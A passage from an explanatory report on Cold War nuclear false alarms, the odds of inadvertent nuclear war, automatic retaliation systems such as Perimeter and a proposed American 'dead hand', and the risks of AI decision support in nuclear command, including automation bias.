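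The usual explanation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, is that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The difference matters because it is harder to write a rule that prevents an unexplained fault than one that keeps training tapes out of live computers.

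Accounts also differ on how long officers believed the data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites had failed to confirm any missiles. According to a later briefing from the National Security Archive, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. If that is right, the cross-check took longer to work than the usual account suggests.

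The June 1980 fault is better understood. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

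SAC also telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, as part of a procedure that had already started. The error came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Until then NORAD had no display showing what it was sending to everyone else.

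One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, tells the story in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles on the way. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

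The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the alarm that night began about half an hour before the reported time of the call. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that turned zeros into 2s, although the figure of 250 does not.

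Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. But officers had seemed confused after deciding that the data were false, and the senators wondered whether the officers would have recognized a real attack if one had followed.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, and he told his superiors so.

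Petrov explained his decision in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). He had been trained to expect a massive attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system had gone into service too early and was "raw." Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because they could not see over the horizon and would have shown nothing for several minutes even in a real attack. Petrov did not claim to have been certain; according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he was "only 50/50."

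The likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. If there were high clouds over the base, which is a guess, they could have reflected enough infrared light to look like a missile's exhaust. The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

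Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that if he had reported an attack, nobody above him would have said a word against it. The BBC also says that he decided not to report the warning and that Soviet protocol was to retaliate. But Petrov told *The Washington Post* that the computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically.

Pavel Podvig, one of the three who traced the sunlight, argues on his site Russian Nuclear Forces (2022) that no launch would have followed. At least three more command centers stood between Petrov's bunker and a decision, and he is sure that one of them would have recognized the error. More importantly, he says, the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than launch on warning. In the 1980s it was working toward launching during an attack. Either way, the leadership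 would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. It would at most have responded to a warning by sending a preliminary command that made retaliation possible.

This is the better-informed view, and Petrov's report would probably not have led to a launch. But Podvig is describing what the procedures called for, and nobody outside Russia knows what Soviet leaders were thinking that night. Some of them were very frightened. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by 1983, told the KGB in a 1981 speech that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). A preliminary command would also have been dangerous in itself if American intelligence had noticed it and wondered what it was for.

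### A Norwegian research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw what looked like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. A single missile would make little sense as an attack on Russia's forces, but it might blind Russian radars by exploding high in the atmosphere before a larger strike.

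The radar was working properly this time. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket saw that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen in the Arctic.

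How close this came to a launch decision is uncertain. The main public evidence that Yeltsin faced one is his own remark, made while his army was doing badly in Chechnya and he had reason to remind people of Russia's strength. Relations with Washington were also fairly good, which made a surprise attack hard to believe.

### How much one alarm proves

A warning of nuclear attack is usually more likely to be false than real, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that each time officers check their sensors, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way. The sensors detect 99 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks when there is none. Only about 1 percent of the warnings would then be real.

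A million checks would include 100 real attacks, and the sensors would detect 99 of them. The other 999,900 checks would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real, so an alarm means about a 1 percent chance of attack. Even if better software, perhaps using AI, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to only 9 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a second source matters. If another sensor of the same quality also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 50 percent, and if it shows nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently. The June 1980 fault was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's combined sensor results. SAC could catch the error because it also received some sensor data directly. Afterwards, SAC's duty officers had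 instructions to compare the direct data with NORAD's results, under most conditions, before they alerted the bombers.

The starting probability matters just as much. If a crisis raises it to 1 in 100, a single alarm from the first sensor means a 50 percent chance of attack. A false alarm is then about fifty times more believable than before, even though the equipment's reliability hasn't changed. A government is therefore most likely to be fooled when it already expects an attack.

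Odom, who made the calls to Brzezinski, had received a call himself at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, about a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm caused by a radar tracking an old rocket body. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." That fall he argued against launching American missiles in response to electronic warnings. He wrote in a memo released by the National Security Archive (2019) that the systems were "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are under ..."

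### From one year to a century

A small yearly risk adds up over decades, just as a weekly risk adds up over a long crisis. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
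| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

We can't determine from the historical record which row to use. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be 92 percent. The absence of nuclear war over those 81 years therefore somewhat favors the lower figure but is quite compatible with the higher one. It is strong evidence against a risk of 5 percent a year, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would then have been less than 2 percent.

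The yearly risk has surely varied. It was higher in 1962 than in 1995, and Soviet fears of a first strike probably made 1983 more dangerous than the years around it. This variation can have little effect on the total risk over a long period. A century with ninety calm years at 0.1 percent and ten dangerous ones at 5 percent carries a 45 percent risk of war, almost the same as a hundred years at the average rate. But the ten dangerous years account for about 85 percent of that risk, so preventing or shortening crises would reduce it far more than making calm years safer.

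Applying a single best guess of the yearly risk across a century tends to overstate the total risk, because it ignores uncertainty about the rate. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is 1 percent, and a known rate of 1 percent would give a 63 percent risk over a century. With the uncertainty included, the risk is 47 percent, because in half the cases the world is fairly safe throughout.

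The years are not independent either. A crisis can last from one year into the next, but a false alarm can make later years safer if engineers fix its cause, as they did after the alarms of 1960, 1980 and 1983. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the total risk of nuclear war would be about 18 percent, whether over a century or forever. Nuclear war becomes nearly certain in the long run only if the yearly risk stops falling.

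### Published estimates

Two studies have tried to estimate the risk by very different methods. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) broke one route to war into steps: a false alarm occurs, officers take it seriously enough to pass it upward, and leaders believe it and launch. The model treats alarms as random events occurring at an average rate, and it draws on the American conference records from around 1980, among other sources. Its results range from small fractions of a percent a year to several percent.

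The width of that range is the most informative part of the result. Researchers can estimate how often false alarms occur, since there have been many. No leader has ever launched because of one, so there is no comparable record for estimating how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch. The result also depends on whether leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time or only during a crisis.

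For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the forecasters. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24 percent and 0.05 percent a year.

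The experts know the subject but may overestimate the risk because their work is to worry about it, while the forecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has had practice at predicting nuclear wars. The survey is also hard to compare directly with the 2013 study, because it includes deliberate war and every nuclear-armed state but leaves out wars that kill fewer than 10 million people. Still, if the upper end of the 2013 range were right, the risk from false alarms alone would be higher than the median expert's estimate for all causes combined.

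### Luck and safeguards

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason to expect accidents. Some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly connected that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen eventually. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add to the complexity.

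The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found more close calls than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistakenly reported a real launch. Later in the 1960s, the Air Force kept a bomber with nuclear weapons flying near Thule, partly so that its crew could tell commanders whether a loss of contact with the radar there meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders could have mistaken the loss of contact with both for an attack.

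Sagan thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He also criticizes officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician instead of the system's design. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, complained of "complacency" about handling false alerts. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own, a US defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

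The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed dozens of crises and technical incidents in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and concluded that the world had rarely, if ever, been as close to nuclear war as people say. He credits cautious leaders and safeguards that worked. The five alarms fit his account fairly well. People doubted each one within minutes, usually for good reasons, and none is known to have brought a leader to the point of ordering a launch.

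Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, objects to this kind of reasoning in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017). He calls an outcome lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, and he thinks historians and officials give control too much credit because things turned out well. Petrov's case partly supports him. According to Podvig, the designers of the Soviet satellites were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals. Petrov, the officer on duty that night, was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs, according to Russia Matters. An officer who knew less about the software might have trusted it more. But on Podvig's account, even an officer who trusted it would not have started a war.

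Much of this dispute is about whether the safeguards could all fail together. If three separate checks stood between a possible threat and a launch, and each let through one false alarm in a hundred, only one false alarm in a million would pass all three. At the American rate of about 98 possible threats a year, the yearly risk would be roughly 1 in 10,000. But if fear during a crisis weakened every check at once, so that each let through one false alarm in five, one in 125 would pass all three. Ten false alarms would then carry an almost 8 percent risk of a launch.

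Tertrais's evidence is strong for ordinary times, when there have been a great many alarms and people have caught all of them. It is much weaker for severe crises, because there have been few. Most of the detailed records are American, and even those are incomplete. The public learned only in 2012 of a third alarm in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, and its details were still classified then. Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had its own training-tape accident in the 1970s, but almost nothing is known about it.

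## Systems that retaliate automatically

In each of the false alarms between 1960 and 1995, someone had time to doubt the data. An automatic retaliation system gives people less opportunity to do so, because once set conditions are met, it issues or relays a launch order with little or no further human decision. The Soviet Union built something close to such a system, and two American specialists want the United States to build its own.

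### Fail-deadly design

On many electric trams, the driver has to keep a handle pressed, and the tram stops if the driver collapses. This design is fail-safe because a failure leaves the machine in a harmless state. A fail-deadly design attacks when something fails. Early B-52 bombers carried a fail-deadly system, according to War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. If enemy defenses disabled the crew, the bombs would still explode once the aircraft sank below a set altitude.

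A government that wants to retaliate even if its leaders are killed can involve people to varying degrees. Under pre-delegated authority, leaders tell officers in advance when they may launch without a further order. Britain's letters of last resort work this way, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025). In a semi-automatic system, sensors and computers check whether the conditions for retaliation hold, but a crew still has to act. A fully automatic system, often called a doomsday machine, launches without a crew.

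People design all of these systems and choose to use them, but the systems differ in when a person makes the last decision. An officer with delegated authority or a crew in a bunker decides after the attack, while the last human decision with a fully automatic system is to switch it on.

### Perimeter

By the 1980s American submarine missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten command bunkers. A submarine close to the Soviet coast might have destroyed the leadership in Moscow before anyone there could give an order. Soviet designers had been working since 1974 on a backup called Perimeter that would send the order anyway. It entered service in January 1985. Medvedev used its nickname, "Dead Hand," in his exchange with Trump in 2025.

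Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, explained to *Wired* how the system worked. It normally stayed off until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff's war room. If the link worked and there were no further signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour, officials were probably still alive to order retaliation themselves, and the system shut down. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

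The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about Perimeter, describes three officers in that bunker. They would decide whether to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. By these accounts, Perimeter was semi-automatic and also delegated authority, since the machine's main function was to establish whether the right to decide had passed to the crew.

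The command missile is the best-documented part. The Yuzhnoye design bureau adapted it from an existing intercontinental missile and replaced the warhead with a radio transmitter meant to work through jamming and nuclear explosions. Of seven test flights between 1979 and 1986, six succeeded and one partly succeeded.

Until 1991 the United States had a similar rocket system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which put radio transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri. In a war, these missiles would have broadcast a recorded launch message to bombers, submarines and silos that had lost other contact. But the American system had no sensors and could not take over the authority to order a launch. Someone with that authority had to give the order first, and the crews who received it had to act on it. Bruce Blair, an American specialist who described Perimeter in the *New York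 Times* in 1993, thought that the signal from Perimeter's rocket could launch many Russian silo missiles directly.

Former Soviet officials contradict one another about how much of Perimeter was automatic. General Varfolomey Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that in a crisis Perimeter could launch every missile by itself, even with all the command centers destroyed. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who helped run a missile research institute, agreed that a design had been rejected and said that Korobushin himself had advised against it. Vitaly Katayev, a senior Communist Party adviser on arms, insisted that a system was working by the early 1980s but that officials had to switch it on by hand.

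Some of these men were probably talking about different designs. Hoffman reports that the Soviets designed a system that needed no human crew, but rejected it as crazy. Danilevich and Surikov were probably describing that design, and Katayev the one that Moscow built. This still does not explain Korobushin's account. Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic" by 2007, and Pavel Podvig also says that people have to act before it launches anything. On balance, the testimony suggests that the system relies on a human crew, but nearly all the evidence comes from interviews.

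The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational. Viktor Yesin, who held a senior post in those forces in the 1990s, has said that it works and has been improved. Neither statement establishes whether the bunker is still staffed.

### Why a leader might wait

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if he died.

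Suppose a warning has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a real attack would have an even chance of killing everyone able to order retaliation. If the leader waits, there is a 5 percent chance that an attack goes unanswered, but if he fires at once, there is a 90 percent chance that he has started a nuclear war over a false alarm. A frightened leader might still fire. An automatic backup that works nine times out of ten would cut the chance of an unanswered attack to 0.5 percent, giving him much less reason to hurry.

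The enemy's calculation changes too. Killing the leadership is attractive only if it prevents retaliation, so a backup removes most of the gain.

This is a good argument, but it covers only half of the problem, because Perimeter protects the launch order and not the missiles that have to receive it. A leader who expects to lose his silos in fifteen minutes still has a reason to launch on warning, regardless of who survives in the bunker. The argument therefore works best for a country whose submarines or mobile launchers would survive, which is already fairly safe. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most likely to bring AI into their nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

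### Kahn's machine and Dr. Strangelove

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case of automatic retaliation, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors around the United States detected, say, five nuclear explosions. Kahn pointed out that the machine was frightening, hard to escape and perhaps cheap, all useful qualities in a deterrent. He rejected it because nobody could control it. One failure would kill everyone, including people in countries that had no part in the conflict.

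A fixed trigger also lets an enemy who knows the threshold attack just below it. An attacker could drop four bombs without setting off Kahn's machine. Lowering the threshold to one bomb would prevent this, but a single accident could then end the world.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that retaliates automatically, and plans to announce it the following Monday. Before then, an American general sends his bombers to attack without permission. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, complains that such a machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret.

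Moscow kept Perimeter secret too, and the public learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. A secret backup could still serve Yarynich's purpose of reassuring Soviet leaders, but it could not deter an attacker who did not know about it. Lowther and McGiffin, the two Americans who want a similar system, claim that Washington did find out and used its published doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders, but they do not say when this happened.

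An opponent who has heard of the system must also believe it is switched on. That is hard to prove, because satellites can photograph troop movements but not software, and a leader who can turn a system on can usually turn it off. In the published version of their study, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate its system, announce it publicly or confirm it in private. They add that partial belief may be enough. The claimant who valued the disputed island at 5 points and war at a loss of 100 could tolerate a 5 percent risk of war. If it saw a 10 percent chance that its rival's system was on and would fire, it should give way.

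The opponent also has to believe that complying will keep the machine from attacking. Otherwise the opponent gains nothing by complying and may be tempted to strike first.

Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, had the advantage of launching only after a nuclear explosion. None of the false alarms from 1960 to 1995 involved one, so Perimeter would not have launched over any of them.

Perimeter could still have launched in error. In a crisis, a single weapon might explode by accident, or a third country might fire one, while conventional bombing or a power failure cut the line to the General Staff. All of the system's launch conditions would then be met, and none of the publicly described checks would establish who was responsible for the explosion. In the film, too, the sensors work perfectly and detect a real bomb that neither government wanted to drop.

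### A proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons were reducing the time a president had to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five or more times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with 15 to 30 for a ballistic missile. A stealthy cruise missile might arrive without warning.

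Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies. The United States could put missiles on roads and railways so that more would survive, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, or place its own fast weapons near Russia and China to push them into arms control. They found drawbacks in each and proposed a fourth, a command system based on AI. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the response that applied and direct the forces. They admitted that AI often fails, and said they cared less about which remedy Washington chose than about the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

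Five years later they gave more detail in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would authorize that response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and any disagreement would bring in a human.

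The two authors say that this avoids giving decision-making authority to AI. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) had described their original plan as giving AI control of the launch button. Field's description is more accurate for automatic mode. The president would have chosen the responses, perhaps years earlier, but software would decide whether an attack was under way and which imagined attack it most resembled.

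Their system would also lack Perimeter's main protection against error, because it would respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded. It would launch on warning without a president's decision. It would depend on the same kinds of sensors that produced the false alarms of the Cold War, and several algorithms reading the same corrupted data could easily produce the same wrong answer. There are also no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train them on.

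O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the original article, denied that the threat was new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives leaders more time. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could destroy Washington with little warning, but that was already true in the Cold War.

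O'Brien also doubted that a machine would have reliable data. An enemy would feed it false information before a war and attack its satellites and communication lines once the war began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned that a computer can master the board game Go, but in Go the positions of the stones are never in doubt. If designers built the system to tolerate missing or contradictory signals, it might do no better than the people it replaced.

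He preferred mobile command posts, spare communication links, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort on American submarines. These are better remedies for the problem Lowther and McGiffin identified. American submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack, so the danger is that no one would be left to give them an order, and that danger does not require a response within six minutes. The letters carry a risk, because a crew that can launch without word from the president could do so wrongly. Automatic mode would also break the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, to keep "a human in the loop" for critical actions.

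### Testing whether automation makes threats believable

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use it to coerce others. A leader's suicidal threat might be easier to believe if the decision were handed to a computer, because fear of the consequences would not stop a computer from carrying it out.

Three survey experiments in Britain used a scenario set in 2030, with Putin still in power and Russian troops invading Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, the weapons were under ordinary human control. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch them automatically if warning sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions,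 British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version. Each version included a sentence stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study, in February 2024, dropped that sentence to make the test harder. The third, in October 2024, gave both versions to 117 members of Parliament in random order.

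| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher with automation | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

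Automation helped the threat in every study, but not in the same way. In the theory, people back down because they find an automated threat more believable. Only the first study, which had the bluntest wording, found that people both believed the automated threat more and were more likely to back down. The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out, but the nine-point difference amounts to only about ten people in a group of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to something unprecedented. The experiment tested neither explanation.

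Participants had also read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons, after which the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent on average. Making the threat explicit raised that estimate by about four percentage points, while automating it added less than one.

The surveys also skipped the hardest part of the strategy by telling everyone that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Moscow was bluffing. Even when told this, between 42 and 47 percent of the public in the first study supported defying Putin. The results are enough to show why a reckless leader might be tempted to build such a system, but Schwartz and Horowitz say plainly that no state should build one.

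### The value of hesitation

Nathan Orlando defends human judgment in "Salvific User Error" (2026), an article in *Survival*, the journal of the London research institute IISS. He examines how that judgment has helped avert nuclear use. The title refers to a mistake that saves people. To a designer, an officer who doubts a correctly displayed warning, as Petrov did, is a fault in the system.

The chance that a bunker crew will refuse to launch weakens deterrence less than it seems to. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 points by destroying the enemy's leadership without retaliation, and lose 100 if the enemy retaliated. If the crew would refuse to launch half the time, the attack still has an expected loss of 45 points. The attacker would expect to gain only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below about 9 percent. A crew that refused half the time would also halve the number of mistaken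 launches.

Hesitation is more dangerous when the attacker is desperate. A government convinced that it is about to be attacked might value striking first at 100 points, and retaliation would then have to be at least 50 percent likely to deter it. People can also make the opposite mistake, launching when a well-made machine would have waited. The known cases of restraint all come from a world that avoided nuclear war, so they are bound to make human judgment look good.

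Retaliation for the destruction of one's own capital is already the easiest nuclear threat to believe, so automation can add little to its credibility. Automation adds the most credibility to threats that a sane person would probably not carry out, such as firing a nuclear weapon at Britain because NATO aircraft had attacked Russian troops in Estonia. A crew's refusal to fire would also be most valuable in those cases.

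## AI that informs nuclear decisions

A government can leave every launch decision to people and still rely on AI for much of what those people know. Specialists use the term "decision support" for software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. Governments are far more likely to adopt such software than anything like Perimeter. Its mistakes could still contribute to a war, because a president with ten minutes to respond knows little beyond what his staff can show him.

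### How far it has gone

Computers have processed missile warnings since the Cold War. Mishra and Reiner describe today's early-warning software as rule-based. Programmers write rules for recognizing a launch and calculating the missile's path, and human operators check the result. The same data always produce the same answer, so engineers can trace a mistake. In machine learning, developers instead train software on many examples, and it classifies new cases using statistical patterns from those examples rather than written rules. Machine learning often works better on noisy data, but even the developers may be unable to explain a particular result.

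The best-documented newer system is Pathfinder at NORAD, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, and operators could not see it all together. NORAD watches for aircraft as well as missiles, so Pathfinder is only partly a nuclear system.

Planning is at an earlier stage. US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2025 that it would use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Saalman, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, 2026). The command added that it needed data scientists and suitable computing platforms, which suggests the work had barely begun.

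Progress since then seems modest. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, and had used AI in the war with Iran. Their only nuclear example was the cybersecurity of NC3. Former American officials told ChinaTalk that people who work on nuclear weapons had asked why they needed to discuss AI at all when major modernization programs were already running late or over budget.

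| Function | Status in the United States | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | In use, mostly with fixed rules | Software identifies launches and paths, and people check them |
| Data fusion | In use | Pathfinder combines more than 300 sensors |
| Planning and decision support | Planned | Strategic Command's testimony of March 2025 |
| Communications | Partly in use, with few details | Mishra and Reiner describe software that scans messages for signs of rising tension |
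| Cyber defense | Under way | Scharre and Depp mention it without details |

Experts disagree about whether any of this counts as AI in nuclear command. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That same month, Mishra and Reiner listed AI tools already in those systems. They differ partly because Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI. But Strategic Command had told Congress that it saw opportunities to bring machine learning into "the nuclear systems architecture," so at least one state seems to intend it. Nobody has publicly shown that machine learning is used in the last steps before a launch decision.

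Little would prevent the United States from integrating AI into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) more quickly. After a workshop, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that interest in AI for American NC3 was growing faster than knowledge of the risks, and that no government guidance existed to constrain future integration.

### The case for using it

Few advocates of AI in nuclear command and control want a machine to order a nuclear strike. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models (systems trained on text to produce text), to understand how a crisis might escalate. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, called AI a "force multiplier" in October 2024 and said that it should inform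 decisions but never make them.

The most valuable gain from AI would be fewer false alarms. In June 1980, a program that compared the command posts' screens could have immediately flagged that they disagreed. In 1983, software might have recognized that sunlight could be misleading the satellite. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing warning systems are already semi-automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

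Better software might also detect weak signals sooner, such as those from a cruise missile flying low over the sea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that faster processing of satellite and radar data would give leaders more time. Saalman cites a 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which similarly argued that where nuclear-armed states distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information.

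Rhombus is an American company that sells prediction software to the Air Force. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, its officials said they had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like nuclear preparations but was not. Rhombus has a product to sell, but the benefit it describes is plausible, since both governments would want to know about such a false alarm.

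However, a system that warns earlier also tends to raise more false alarms, just as a more sensitive smoke detector goes off more often when someone makes toast. Better software can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but its owners choose how to use the improvement. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that governments fear missed attacks (false negatives) as well as false alarms. A government afraid of losing its silos may use most of the improvement to catch attacks earlier, and end up with nearly as many false alarms as before.

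### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to question it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when officers are short of time, under stress and looking at ambiguous evidence. Su and colleagues describe a slower effect, in which operators who use a system for years come to mistake its suggestions for their own judgment.

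Suppose a duty officer's software has been right every night for three years. One night it reports an attack with 97 percent confidence, but a radar that should detect the missiles shows nothing. The officer knows that radars fail, so he assumes this one has and passes the warning on. If the software had not reported an attack, he would have called an engineer about the radar.

Defenders of decision support reply that people can also distrust machines, as Petrov did, and that a trained officer will catch many of the software's mistakes. This is true if the officer has evidence besides the software's conclusion. Suppose the software lets through one false alarm in ten, and an officer who examines the evidence himself also lets through one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one false alarm in a hundred gets past both. But if the officer sees only the software's conclusion, he is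 wrong whenever it is wrong, so one in ten still gets through and his check adds nothing.

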